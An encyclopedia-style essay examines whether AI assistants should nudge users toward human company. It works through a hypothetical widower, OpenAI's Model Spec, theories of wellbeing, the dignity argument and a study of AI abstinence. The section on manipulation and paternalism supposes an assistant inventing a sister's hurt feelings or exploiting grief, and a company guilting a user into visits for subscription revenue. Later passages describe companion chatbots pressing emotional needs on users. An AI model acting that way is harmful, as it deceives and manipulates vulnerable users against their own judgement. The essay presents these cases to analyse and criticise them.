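# The ethics of AI systems that encourage people to connect with other people

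## What it means for an AI to encourage human connection

*Outward encouragement* here means anything an AI system does to make a user's contact with other people more likely. For example, a chatbot may suggest that a user call a relative, ask how a friendship is going, or offer to arrange a dinner. The aim usually comes from the company that trained the system. People disagree about whether companies should build in this behaviour at all, how far it may go, and what should happen when a user doesn't want it.

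The question comes up because many people use chatbots for company. Some use a *companion chatbot*, which its maker designs or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. Others use a general assistant for the same purpose, which the philosopher Shevlin calls "Indirect Social AI" in *All too human?*. He points out that rules written for companion products may not cover it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds emotional reliance on AI to the company's standard safety tests. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to notice when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support, and to respond by encouraging offline contact with real people and professional help. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its policy, but this figure doesn't measure whether users went on to contact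 other people.

Daniel, a hypothetical 68-year-old widower, talks to a general AI assistant for two hours most evenings. His sister lives nearby. He has told the assistant not to send him out to meet people. The example leaves open why he said this and whether he is unhappy, though both matter a good deal. His instruction plainly rules out telling him to get out more, but it is unclear whether it also rules out asking how his sister is or mentioning that she could come to him.

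OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes an example of a standing instruction like Daniel's, in which a user asks the assistant to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, the October 2026 version says that a later instruction from the same person overrides an earlier one, but if the user seems to have forgotten the earlier one, the assistant checks first. So if the user orders a lava cake, the assistant checks with them before ordering it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the assistant should not ask if the order is cupcakes for a child's class. Presumably the instruction was never meant to cover such orders. By the same reasoning, if Daniel asks one evening for help with a letter to his sister, the assistant should help without asking first.

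### Forms of encouragement, from mild to intrusive

The least an assistant can do is avoid discouraging contact. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes a user who wants to stop talking to friends because they never understand. OpenAI labels a reply a violation if it agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on the assistant instead. In Daniel's case, the assistant would not join in when he grumbles about his sister. This restraint counts as a form of encouragement if the developer trains for it with that aim, and it's hard to see what Daniel could object to.

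Asking about other people goes a little further. "How is your sister?" brings up someone Daniel might not have mentioned, though he can answer in three words and move on. A developer can want to support human ties without requiring even this much. When a user in the same document mentions feeling lonely tonight, the reply that OpenAI approves offers to talk and asks what would help most, without bringing up anyone else.

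The next form of encouragement is *rational persuasion*, which means influencing a person by giving them true and relevant reasons to assess. The assistant might remind Daniel that his sister has invited him twice this month, if she has. The approved reply to the user who is giving up on friends is also rational persuasion, since it includes a warning that talking to nobody might leave them lonelier in the long run. Reasons are more demanding for Daniel than a question, because he has to weigh them or brush them off, and he may have weighed them long ago.

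An assistant can also change defaults or timing. It could bring up Daniel's sister at six, when he might still call her, rather than at ten. It could wind the conversation down after an hour unless he asks to go on. These are *nudges*, changes in how options are presented that predictably shift choices without removing any option or making it much harder to choose. They are more intrusive than reasons in one respect, because Daniel can see a reason and reject it but may never notice the timing.

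Limiting the assistant's own availability is a bigger step. If it stops talking to Daniel at eight o'clock whatever he says, it has removed an option, so this is no longer a nudge. The aim is for him to spend the time with people, but he may not, and the withdrawal itself can hurt. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major chatbot updates. When the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, the share of negative posts in its forum rose from 13% to 38%. Replika wasn't trying to encourage human connection, and people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are not typical users, but the reaction suggests that taking away something people have come to rely on can distress them.

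Finally, an assistant can act for the user, by drafting a message to his sister or arranging a meeting with her. This is now practical for ordinary subscribers. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to people who pay $20 a month. Dots can send emails and make purchases through the accounts the user connects. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* gives the example of a Dot that found an article its user had forgotten to bill for, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the user approved. A Dot could prepare and send a message to the user's sister in the same way. Dots come with rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own.

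That approval matters a great deal because Daniel can delete a draft, but he can't undo a message his sister has read. Once she replies that Sunday suits her, he has to either go or turn her down, and turning her down may be worse for him than never having written.

This ordering of forms of encouragement by intrusiveness is only rough. An assistant that gave someone ten reasons a night to see other people would be harder to live with than one that asked a single well-timed question. A more intrusive form is also not always worse. If Daniel asks the assistant to arrange lunch with his sister, arranging it is good service.

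### Manipulation and paternalism

Two further terms can apply at any point on this scale. *Manipulation* is influence that works by getting around or misusing a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about exactly what that requires. The assistant would manipulate Daniel if it told him that his sister was hurt by his silence when it had no idea how she felt. It would also manipulate him if it invoked his late wife's wishes because his grief makes him easier to sway.

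*Paternalism* is interfering with or steering a person for their own good without their agreement. It is defined by motive and lack of consent, whereas manipulation is defined by method, so either can occur without the other. Suppose Daniel's sister pays for his subscription, and the company has the assistant guilt him into visiting her so that she renews. This is manipulative but not paternalistic, because nobody is doing it for Daniel's good. If the assistant instead gave him honest, sensible reasons to see people, for his own sake, every night after he had asked it to stop, it would not be bypassing his judgement, but it would be paternalistic under this broad definition.

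### Loneliness, isolation and solitude

The assistant's reasons to act also depend on what, if anything, is wrong. *Loneliness* is the feeling of lacking connection one wants. *Isolation* is having few contacts, which an outsider could count. *Solitude* is being alone, which may be welcome. Daniel could have few contacts and be content, or have many and still be lonely.

The difference matters because a remedy for one can leave another unchanged. In the podcast that accompanies Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas says that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, but that they don't start the next day any less lonely. If Daniel gets that relief, he feels less lonely for an evening but is just as isolated. Encouragement aimed at his isolation could fill his week with people he doesn't want to see and leave him just as lonely. And if he enjoys his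 solitude, there may be nothing to fix.

### Why silence is not neutral

The assistant affects how Daniel spends his evenings, whatever it says about his sister. Saying nothing about other people is the obvious way to honour his instruction, but the assistant would still influence his social life, so silence needs a justification as well as encouragement.

The company that makes a chatbot chooses how warm it is. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang describes aiming for a middle ground in ChatGPT's default personality, with familiar words like "think" and "remember" but no invented backstory or romantic interests, which would invite unhealthy dependence. Users notice when the warmth changes. After the August 2025 switch to GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder, the De Freitas team found that the share of negative posts in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20%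 to 33%, according to Harvard Gazette.

Whether an assistant remembers details about its users is another design choice. An assistant that recalls Daniel's wife's name is easier to return to than one he has to tell again. OpenAI saw the risk early, and AllSides (2024) quotes the company as saying that remembering key details creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". Users have only coarse control over what the newer agents remember. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that a person can't currently delete single memories from a Dot and must delete the whole agent to clear them.

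Chatbots are also more available than people. The psychologist Anat Perry, in the Harvard Gazette podcast, describes them as always there and always on the user's side, whereas a friend will sometimes say that it's time to get out of bed. The assistant is easier for Daniel to turn to than his sister because it is free at any hour, while she has other things to do in the evenings.

A developer can't avoid making these choices, because any assistant must have some degree of warmth, some memory (or none) and some hours of service. Each setting affects how attractive two hours with the assistant are compared with whatever else Daniel might do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally, in an abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, that people always choose within some arrangement of options, and that customs, private firms and even the weather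 shift what they pick. Objecting to nudging as such is therefore pointless, and a useful objection has to address a particular nudge.

How much the settings reduce Daniel's contact with other people is a separate question. *Displacement* is the loss of human contact that happens when someone spends time with an AI system, or turns to it to meet their needs, instead of going to other people. If Daniel would otherwise spend those two hours watching television alone, the assistant doesn't displace any human contact.

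Someone who thinks the assistant should stay silent can reasonably reply that having an effect on a person differs from aiming at one. A landlord who keeps a comfortable pub affects how often his regulars are home for dinner, but we would judge him differently if he started lecturing them about their marriages. Daniel agreed to use a pleasant assistant, but not to have it press him to see other people. The October 2025 Model Spec contains the same tension. It asks the assistant to support the user's connection to the wider world, but forbids it to steer the user in pursuit of its own agenda. The assistant can follow both instructions only if human contact is one of the user's own goals, and Daniel has said, at least on the face of it, that it isn't one of his.

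The reply seems right but limited. Because no design is neutral, a developer that keeps its assistant silent is still responsible for how warm and available that assistant is. But this doesn't mean the assistant may push Daniel toward his sister. The developer could also let him make some of the choices, such as how much the assistant remembers or whether it may message him first. It would still have to pick the default settings, which many people never change.

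### Who has a stake, and two separate questions

Daniel has the most at stake, since these are his evenings, but his assistant's developer has interests too. A company that profits from his two hours has a motive to keep him talking, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that such incentives can lead AI systems to exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue. Sending him elsewhere can also be self-serving. In its account of how Claude should behave, Anthropic worries that a rigid rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

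His sister has a stake even if she has never used a chatbot, because she may gain or lose her brother's company. The system may also use information about her. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, reports that agents such as Dots and Meta's rival Muse can reach a user's emails and calendar. According to Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, Muse builds a page on each person in the user's life, with birthdays and a history of the relationship, without their consent. Even a friendly invitation can reveal something private. Clubic describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. The assistant should write him a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf that doesn't mention his sobriety.

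An AI that encourages human connection can affect wider society because so many people may use it. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. A design decision that changed how one in a thousand of them spent their evenings would affect 1.2 million people.

Outward encouragement raises two questions that need separate answers. One is whether it is justified at all, meaning whether anyone has good enough reason to want Daniel to see more of people. The other is which means are permitted if it is. Anthropic touches on both when it counts encouraging genuine connection as a mark of real care, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage that thezvi quotes, objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", but it lets the model raise overlooked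 consequences and help the user reconsider.

Someone could therefore believe that Daniel would be better off seeing his sister every week, and still think it would be wrong for his assistant to do more than ask how she is. Someone else could accept reminders and drafted messages in general but see no reason to use them on Daniel, who may be perfectly happy at home.

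## Wellbeing: whether human company is good for people in a way AI company is not

Most people who want Daniel to see more of his sister would say that it would be good for him. Set out as an argument for outward encouragement, that thought has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human connection is a major part of a good life.
2. AI company does not supply the same good.
3. A system that affects a person's life should give weight to that person's good.
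4. So the system has a reason to encourage human connection.

Strictly speaking, the reason in the last line is a reason for the developer, which decides how the system behaves. The first two premises are more disputed than the rest, and whether they are true depends partly on what makes a life good.

Philosophers use *wellbeing* for whatever is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful to them or morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and help other people without necessarily being good for the giver. Similarly, if Daniel visits his sister, the visit might be kind and might get him a hot meal without her company being part of what makes his life go well.

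Few people doubt that relationships are useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods* (2018) cites a decades-long study of adult development that linked them to life satisfaction, health and long life, and an Irish study in which many adults ranked close relationships above every other part of their life plans. But if company is valuable only for its effects, anything with the same effects would be just as valuable, and a good enough chatbot might have them. The claim that AI company can't supply the same good therefore requires a view of what that good is.

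### Three theories of wellbeing

*Hedonism* is the view that wellbeing consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. For a hedonist, Daniel's sister is good for him only to the extent that seeing her makes his life more pleasant overall. If her visits leave him tense and the assistant cheers him up, the assistant is better company. The first premise is then a generalisation with exceptions, and Daniel may be one. The second premise is false in principle, because a pleasure counts the same wherever it comes from. It could still be true in practice if the pleasures of human company last longer, or if an evening with a chatbot makes the next day worse.

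A hedonist could appeal to John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. Perhaps the pleasure of being with someone who has known you since childhood is of a kind that no chatbot can produce. Hooker (2021), in *Does Having Deep Personal Relationships Constitute an Element of Well-Being?*, replies that this still puts the value in the pleasure, not the friendship. A convincing illusion of a friend could then be worth as much as a friend, or more if it felt better.

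*Desire-satisfaction theories* hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) stresses that what counts is whether the desire is fulfilled, not whether the person feels fulfilled. If Daniel wants his sister to be fond of him and she secretly can't stand him, that desire is unfulfilled even if he never finds out, so he can be mistaken about how well his life is going.

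On this view, much depends on what Daniel wants. If he wants some conversation in the evenings, the assistant provides it. But if he wants somebody to care whether he is there, then on the usual view of current AI systems the assistant doesn't provide that, however warm it sounds. And if he really has no wish to see people, their company is not in itself good for him, so the first premise is false in his case.

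Daniel's behaviour is weak evidence about which of these is true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes Heathwood's version of the theory as counting genuine attractions, not mere dispositions to behave. Daniel may open the app every evening because he loves talking to it, or out of habit after washing up. His instruction to the assistant doesn't settle the matter either, because someone can want company and still be sick of being told to find it.

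According to *objective-list theories*, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. In Hooker's view, the leading version's list consists of pleasure, important knowledge, significant achievement, autonomy and deep personal relationships. Objective-list theory is the only one of the three on which the first premise could be true for Daniel whatever he feels or wants.

Hooker tests whether something belongs on the list by comparing two lives that are as alike as possible, except that only one contains it. Daniel might have two futures with equal pleasure, knowledge, achievement and autonomy, only one of which includes deep relationships. Hooker thinks that future is better for him. A sceptic may suspect that people who agree are assuming the sociable future is more fun. Hooker answers that the two could be equal in these other goods, because relationships also bring pain,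 such as the grief Daniel has known as a widower, and take up time that a person could have spent learning or achieving something.

The reply shows that the comparison is coherent, but the verdict still rests on intuition, and the reply offers no further argument to someone who thinks neither future is better. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which sets out the same three theories for people who design assistants, raises a more practical difficulty. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and it isn't clear that they may then disregard a person whose preferences don't match it, which should trouble a developer with a billion users.

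Hooker's own version also requires more than human company. By his definition, two people have a deep relationship only if they have a strong, lasting affection for each other and a lasting understanding of many aspects of each other's character. That usually takes years of doing things together. Daniel and his sister may already have such a relationship, but a weekly coffee morning with strangers would not provide one for a long time, if ever.

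Hooker adds that a deep relationship is part of your wellbeing only if the other person has qualities that merit your affection. In his example, a good sibling feels affection for a bad one out of a sense of duty. He says the relationship may make the good sibling's life morally better but doesn't benefit that sibling. So if Daniel's sister is selfish and cruel, even a theory that counts relationships as part of wellbeing gives no reason to think he is missing out by avoiding her. An assistant that has heard only his side can't easily tell whether she is.

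### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. Inside it, you would float in a tank while believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people say they would not plug in for life, and many judge that a life in the machine would be worse for the person living it. Some of that reluctance might come from a sense of duty to the people left outside. The Happier Lives Institute rules this out by asking the reader to imagine being the last person alive.

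If life in the machine is worse, then how things feel from the inside can't be all that matters, and hedonism is false. The other two theories can each explain why it is worse. A desire theorist will say that you wanted to make a friend, and the experience of making one didn't fulfil that desire. An objective-list theorist will say that friendship is good for you and you had none.

People often use Nozick's experience machine to argue against AI companions, and the argument fits one sort of user well. Someone who has spent a year confiding in an online friend, without knowing that the friend is a chatbot, is in a similar position to someone in the machine. Daniel is not in that position if he knows he is talking to an AI, believes that it feels nothing for him, and is content with that.

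A hedonist judges this case like the original, by how pleasant Daniel's life is. A desire theorist may reach the opposite verdict, because the machine left people's desires unfulfilled without their knowledge, whereas Daniel wanted a pleasant talk and had one. An objective-list theorist can still say that his life lacks friendship, but can no longer count deception among its faults. Nozick's machine also replaces an entire life, while the assistant replaces two hours that Daniel might otherwise have spent watching television. The experience machine is therefore good evidence that wellbeing depends on more than feelings, but much weaker evidence that a contented user who knows what he is talking to is badly off.

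A user can know that a chatbot isn't a person and still respond as if it were. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman in a café talking to an old friend who reassured her when she lost her job, and who turns out to be a chatbot. Klenk argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as the words of someone who means them, and that this works even on users who don't believe it. But novels and films do something similar, and nobody thinks that crying at a film shows confusion about whether the characters exist. A rough test is how a user reacts to a reminder that nobody is there. A user who shrugs has probably understood the situation all along, while one who gets upset may have been relying on someone being there.

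### What a person can give that a chatbot can't

A *relational good* is a good that exists only between people, such as being cared about by someone who could have chosen otherwise. Companionship, affection and trust are common examples. By this definition an AI can't supply relational goods, which makes the second premise true without any argument. A defender of the premise therefore has to explain why these goods can exist only between people.

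Aristotle's answer in the *Nicomachean Ethics* is that friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and each knows that the other does. He says nobody calls a fondness for wine friendship, since the wine can't return it and it would be absurd to wish the wine well. On the usual view, the same is true of Daniel's assistant, which doesn't wish him anything and has no good of its own for him to wish it.

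Other traditions are less demanding. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) points to the Epicurean idea of a friend as someone whose presence reduces fear and brings tranquillity, which may not strictly require reciprocity. It also points to Confucian ethics, which gives moral weight to unequal relationships such as that of parent and child. The Epicurean view seems to allow an AI assistant to count as a friend, but Epicurus was a hedonist, so this returns to the earlier disagreement about pleasure. The Confucian examples give less support for including AI, because parent and child are both people.

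Daniel's sister can also offer him the knowledge that she chose to spend time with him. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in remarks reported by News Anyway, borrows the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein's word "mattering" for knowing that someone spends time with you because you matter to them. He thinks an AI can't give anyone this, because talking to people is simply what it does. Daniel's assistant would be just as patient with anyone who picked up his phone, while his sister has to give up something else to visit him.

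Anat Perry has tested part of this idea. In experiments she describes on the Harvard Gazette podcast, people received identical replies but valued them more when they believed the replies came from a human rather than ChatGPT. Her explanation is that empathy is a meaningful signal because people have limited time and attention and don't give them to everyone. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) develops the idea, proposing that real empathy is evidence of how close someone is to us and whether they are likely to be there in future.

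This explains the preference well but doesn't quite justify it. If empathy is valuable because it predicts future help, an assistant that is certain to be available tomorrow doesn't need to signal that help is coming. A defender of human company has to add either that people can do things for Daniel that the assistant can't, such as sit with him in hospital, or that being chosen is good in itself and not just as evidence of future help. The defence then has to rest on the theories of wellbeing rather than on psychology.

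People also want to be needed. If Daniel nursed his wife through her last illness, he may miss looking after someone more than he misses being looked after, and kindness from an assistant would not help with that. His sister might need a lift to the doctor, but a chatbot can only pretend to need him. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companion chatbots that frequently expressed needs of their own, which made users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. She had the burden of being needed, but as far as anyone knows, her reassurance helped nobody.

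Friendship also involves mutual vulnerability. Friends can hurt each other, and the one who is hurt can demand an explanation. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the structure of AI companionship rules this out. The norms of personal relationships presuppose that each party's contributions are their own, and that no outsider can rewrite how either party behaves or replace one of them while the relationship continues. The company that runs a companion chatbot can do both. Lange's examples include Character.AI, where tighter content filters in 2023 and 2024 left characters that people had talked to for months evasive or unwilling to discuss familiar topics. A user can complain to the character, but the character didn't decide to change the filters and can't answer for that decision.

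Lange concludes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to design a system that cultivates the expectations of a relationship when the company keeps this kind of power over the relationship. The argument is strongest against a companion that promises always to be there, and weaker against a plain assistant whose user expects a service and knows that services change. Its strength is that it doesn't depend on whether the AI has a mind. Even if an AI really did care about Daniel, their friendship would be precarious if its maker could edit its affections overnight.

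Most of the other arguments do depend on that. According to the encyclopedia's entry on relationship goods, genuine companionship requires access to another individual's mind, though the entry also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Brake's qualification that true artificial intelligence might one day change this. If a future system could care about people and turn them down, it could choose Daniel, and the second premise would need a new defence.

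Finally, praise means more from someone who could have withheld it. Philosophers influenced by Hegel, such as Axel Honneth, argue that people gain self-respect through recognition from others. If Daniel's sister says his letter is good, he learns something, because she has told him when earlier letters were pompous. Developers can and should make assistants less flattering. A stricter assistant would give Daniel more accurate feedback, but whether it would also give him recognition depends again on whether there is anyone there to recognise him.

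### The dignity argument

A more radical objection to AI company also centres on recognition. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that people who treat chatbots as friends or advisers fail to respect themselves.

One argument starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of dignity. If a stranger is standing on your foot, you can demand that he get off, without having to persuade him that the world would be better if he moved or appeal to his kindness. You thereby assert your own standing and acknowledge his, because a demand makes sense only if you address it to someone who can understand it and act on it. This kind of respect has to be mutual, and on this view, granting it to something that can't grant it back is a form of submission.

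They illustrate this with the story that the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse a consul. A horse in the senate might be funny, but having to listen respectfully to its opinions would humiliate the senators. Current chatbots can't respond to moral reasons any more than the horse could, although they are far better at seeming to. Asking a chatbot for the weather forecast is harmless because such a command doesn't treat it as an equal. Companion chatbots are the most extreme case because they are meant to be treated like people.

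Van der Rijt and colleagues object to companion chatbots on grounds of dignity rather than wellbeing. They accept that the chatbots may help with loneliness, but argue that putting your interests above your dignity is a classic way of failing to respect yourself. This objection would stand even if AI company were very good for people, so it doesn't support the premise that AI company is less good for them than human company.

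The argument seems to prove too much. Daniel may well talk to his late wife's photograph, which can't recognise his standing, and nobody would think the habit degrading. People also talk to their dogs all day without degrading themselves. The senators' position is degrading because they have to defer to the horse. A user who obeyed a chatbot, or gave up things he cared about to please it, would be in a similar position, but Daniel isn't when he tells his assistant about the garden. The paper does allow for harmless make-believe, such as thanking a toaster, but doubts that users can keep up the pretence with something so lifelike. Presumably some can't, and the argument is a good reason to worry about them, but it gives little reason to think that Daniel is debasing himself.

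The argument also counts against outward encouragement. On this view, taking personal advice from a chatbot is itself a failure of self-respect, so an assistant that advises Daniel to ring his sister is inviting him to demean himself, however good the advice. Anyone persuaded by the argument should want assistants that seem less human, not assistants that urge people to go out.

### The case for AI company

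*In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues including Bloom, defends the other side. It sets aside whether AI can feel empathy and considers how people feel when AI expresses empathy to them. It argues that human lives could go better if more people felt heard and cared for.

Inzlicht and colleagues base part of their case on the quality of AI replies. In one study, healthcare professionals compared replies to medical questions on Reddit and judged ChatGPT's bedside manner to be better than that of verified doctors. The raters were not the patients, as Inzlicht and colleagues point out, so the study doesn't show that anyone felt cared for. They also argue that human empathy has failings. People get tired. They also avoid empathising with strangers and favour their own group, which ChatGPT did not do in Inzlicht and colleagues' informal trials. People are also more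 willing to confide in a machine because they worry less about being judged. Daniel, for example, might tell his assistant things about his marriage that he would never tell his sister.

They answer the charge of fakery by comparing chatbots to fiction. A viewer can be moved by a television character without believing the character exists, and a user may be able to take comfort from a chatbot in the same way. They insist that users must know what they are talking to, and that hiding this is dishonest and manipulative. On that condition, the defence fits the contented Daniel in the experience-machine variant very well.

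The paper defending AI sympathy also concedes that people who get used to tireless sympathy may come to find ordinary friends disappointing, which could worsen the loneliness that AI was supposed to relieve. It adds that they may lose the habit of comforting each other, and that sympathy without judgement can encourage people to behave badly. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* makes these risks its main argument. It argues that asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition and may bring unwanted advice, so people with a chatbot to hand will stop asking for sympathy, and then stop giving it. The two papers agree that human sympathy is scarce and patchy, but disagree about whether people should work around this or put up with it for the sake of what they learn by asking.

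Inzlicht later wrote in *The Anti-Anti Approach* (2024) that the paper was less about cheering for AI than about answering criticisms he and his co-authors thought were mistaken. By that standard it succeeds, because it shows that calling AI company "only a simulation" does not prove that it does people no good. But it can't show that AI company does people the same good as human company, because it doesn't discuss whether anyone is really empathising.

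### Loneliness as a signal

Bloom discussed AI and loneliness in a 2025 *New Yorker* essay, and he fully accepts that AI can relieve loneliness. According to Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he wrote that AI companions can "make for better company than many real people do". In the interview, he imagines an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits, and asks what could be better than a chatbot that will listen for hours as she repeats herself.

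Bloom worries that people who could switch off loneliness at will might stop doing the things that keep friendships going. In the essay, which Pereira (2025) summarises in *In the News*, he calls loneliness "a little like a toothache of the soul". It pushes people to ring a friend, apologise or become less tiresome company, much as toothache sends them to the dentist. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee similarly says, in the encyclopedia's entry on relationship goods, that a chronic lack of decent social contact sets off the same threat response as hunger, thirst or pain. Bloom adds that people need friends who disagree with them and don't want to hear every story, and he worries most about the young, who have the most to learn from such friends.

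Unlike the arguments about relational goods, this argument should concern a hedonist, because comfort from an AI tonight may lead to a greater loss of happiness later. It also gives a desire theorist a reason for concern if the lonely person wants friends.

How far this argument applies depends partly on whether AI company silences the signal of loneliness or only quietens it for a while. The relief that De Freitas found wears off by the next day, which makes it a disappointing cure but means that the signal returns each morning. The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein, on the Harvard Gazette podcast, takes a darker view of the same finding. He sees the pattern of an addictive technology in a pain that returns daily and a product that relieves it for an evening, especially when a huge company profits from each repetition. Both readings fit the finding, and which is right depends on whether people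 respond to the returning loneliness by seeking out other people or by going back to the AI.

The other is whether the person can act on the signal. A painkiller is a bad substitute for a dentist, but it's fine to take one if there is no dentist. And some of what Daniel feels may not be a signal to do anything. If he misses his wife, his sister can keep him company but can't replace her.

### Solitude, and people with no one to turn to

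This doesn't mean more company is always better. Solitude lets people read, pray, work, or stop performing for others, and many would choose it over a good party. Hooker accepts that a life without deep relationships may have enough other goods to be a good life overall, and time spent on friends leaves less for those goods. Even someone with close friends needs some evenings without them, so a quiet week is no evidence that something is wrong with Daniel.

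The effect of being alone depends greatly on whether a person chose it. Brownlee discusses prisoners in isolation who came to prefer brutal interrogation to more time alone. A writer in a cabin may be just as alone, but can leave. Daniel is closer to the writer if he could see his sister whenever he liked and mostly doesn't, but not if he stays at home because he thinks nobody would want him, even if he would describe his evenings the same way in both cases.

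It's also unclear whether two hours with a talkative assistant count as solitude. Someone who values being alone with his thoughts might object to the assistant for that reason. Time with an AI can replace time alone as well as time with friends, and an assistant designed only to get Daniel to see people wouldn't account for this.

Some people have no friends to turn to instead of a chatbot. Brake describes elderly people who live alone, can't get about much and have no social ties. They can pay someone to cook and clean, but they can't buy a relationship in which someone cares about them. Telling them to reach out to loved ones is useless and rather cruel. In *Relationship-Centered Care*, Shukla, Chen and colleagues (2026) want mental-health chatbots to help users connect with other people, because they think a chatbot can offer only the appearance of connection. But they concede that for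 someone in acute crisis, or with no human support, an AI may be the only resource available, and that designing it to deflect emotional engagement could do harm.

This doesn't make human connection any less valuable for isolated people, who if anything have the most to gain from it. But the assistant's encouragement only helps if it leads to contact with other people. For a housebound woman, the assistant might find a visiting scheme or a telephone group and help her sign up, while keeping her company in the meantime. If neither is available, it should keep her company without urging her to look elsewhere.

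### From wellbeing to a reason to encourage

The third premise is that a system which affects a person's life should give weight to that person's good. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes making human flourishing a measure of success for AI. The premise is much weaker than that, since it requires only that Daniel's good count for something when a developer decides how his assistant will behave.

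The more of someone's life a product takes up, and the more its design shapes that life, the harder it is for its developer to say that the user's good is none of its business. A librarian who lends Daniel a novel needn't ask whether he has seen his family, but the AI talks to him for two hours a night, and its developer decides how much it will remember about his wife. Giving weight to his good might also mean being pleasant company or leaving him in peace, so it doesn't follow that the developer has the standing to steer him.

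Given that premise, the argument gives the developer a *defeasible* reason to encourage human connection, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh or cancel. Its strength depends on which theory of wellbeing is true. If an objective-list theory is true, there is some reason to encourage almost anyone who has decent people within reach, including people who are content without them. If a desire theory is true, the reason exists when the user wants human connection or something it would bring. If hedonism is true, the reason exists when human company would make the user's life more pleasant in the long run, but not when a chatbot would make it more pleasant than human company would.

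Developers can't settle which theory of wellbeing is correct, a question disputed since Plato, but they don't always need to. If a user says that she misses her friends and used to enjoy seeing them, all three theories support encouraging her to see them. The theories disagree about a man who is happy at home and wants nothing more. Only the objective list theory still gives a reason to encourage him to seek company, and it gives less weight than the other two to his own view of his life.

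The user's real alternatives to AI company matter at least as much as the theory of wellbeing. On all three theories, a call to his sister could do Daniel a lot of good if she is kind and lives ten minutes away, but probably wouldn't if she has bullied him since childhood.

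## What studies show about AI use and human contact

The case for encouraging Daniel to see his sister also usually depends on three assumptions about people in general: that time with AI replaces time with people, that people enjoy company more than they expect to, and that an AI's suggestion can get them to seek it out. Researchers have tested the first two many times but have hardly tested the third.

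Many of these studies report effects in *standard deviations*, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If giving something up reduces loneliness by that much, a random person who gave it up will be less lonely than a random person who didn't about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

### Does AI use displace human contact?

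In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and paid them to do so. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites and checked whether participants were sending ChatGPT messages from other devices.

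Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. In-person interactions rose by 0.18 and feelings of social support by 0.10. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely by 0.16. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly. The average difference in time spent socialising wasn't significant either, though it grew over the fortnight.

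For 84% of these people, the most frequent use of ChatGPT was getting things done, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said afterwards that they had asked family for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked an AI. So an assistant can displace human contact even when people aren't using it for company.

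The people who benefited most from no longer using the AI were those who had held an account longest, not those who had used it most heavily. This suggests that the cause is a settled habit of asking the AI first, rather than the number of hours spent with it.

The main doubts about the study concern the payment and who took part. The fourteen-day group earned an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group $5.71. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. Because they were paid to give up AI and asked most days how many people they had seen, they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Only 74% of the one-day group finished the last main survey, compared with 86% of the others, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this. The study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40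 a week, so it may have left out people who rely on an assistant for company and would want much more.

The experiment is therefore decent evidence that everyday AI use displaces a little human contact among people who could easily do without it. It provides little evidence about the effects of talking to AI for two hours every evening. Even among those who abstained for two weeks, about as many reported little or no change in their social lives (42%) as reported an improvement.

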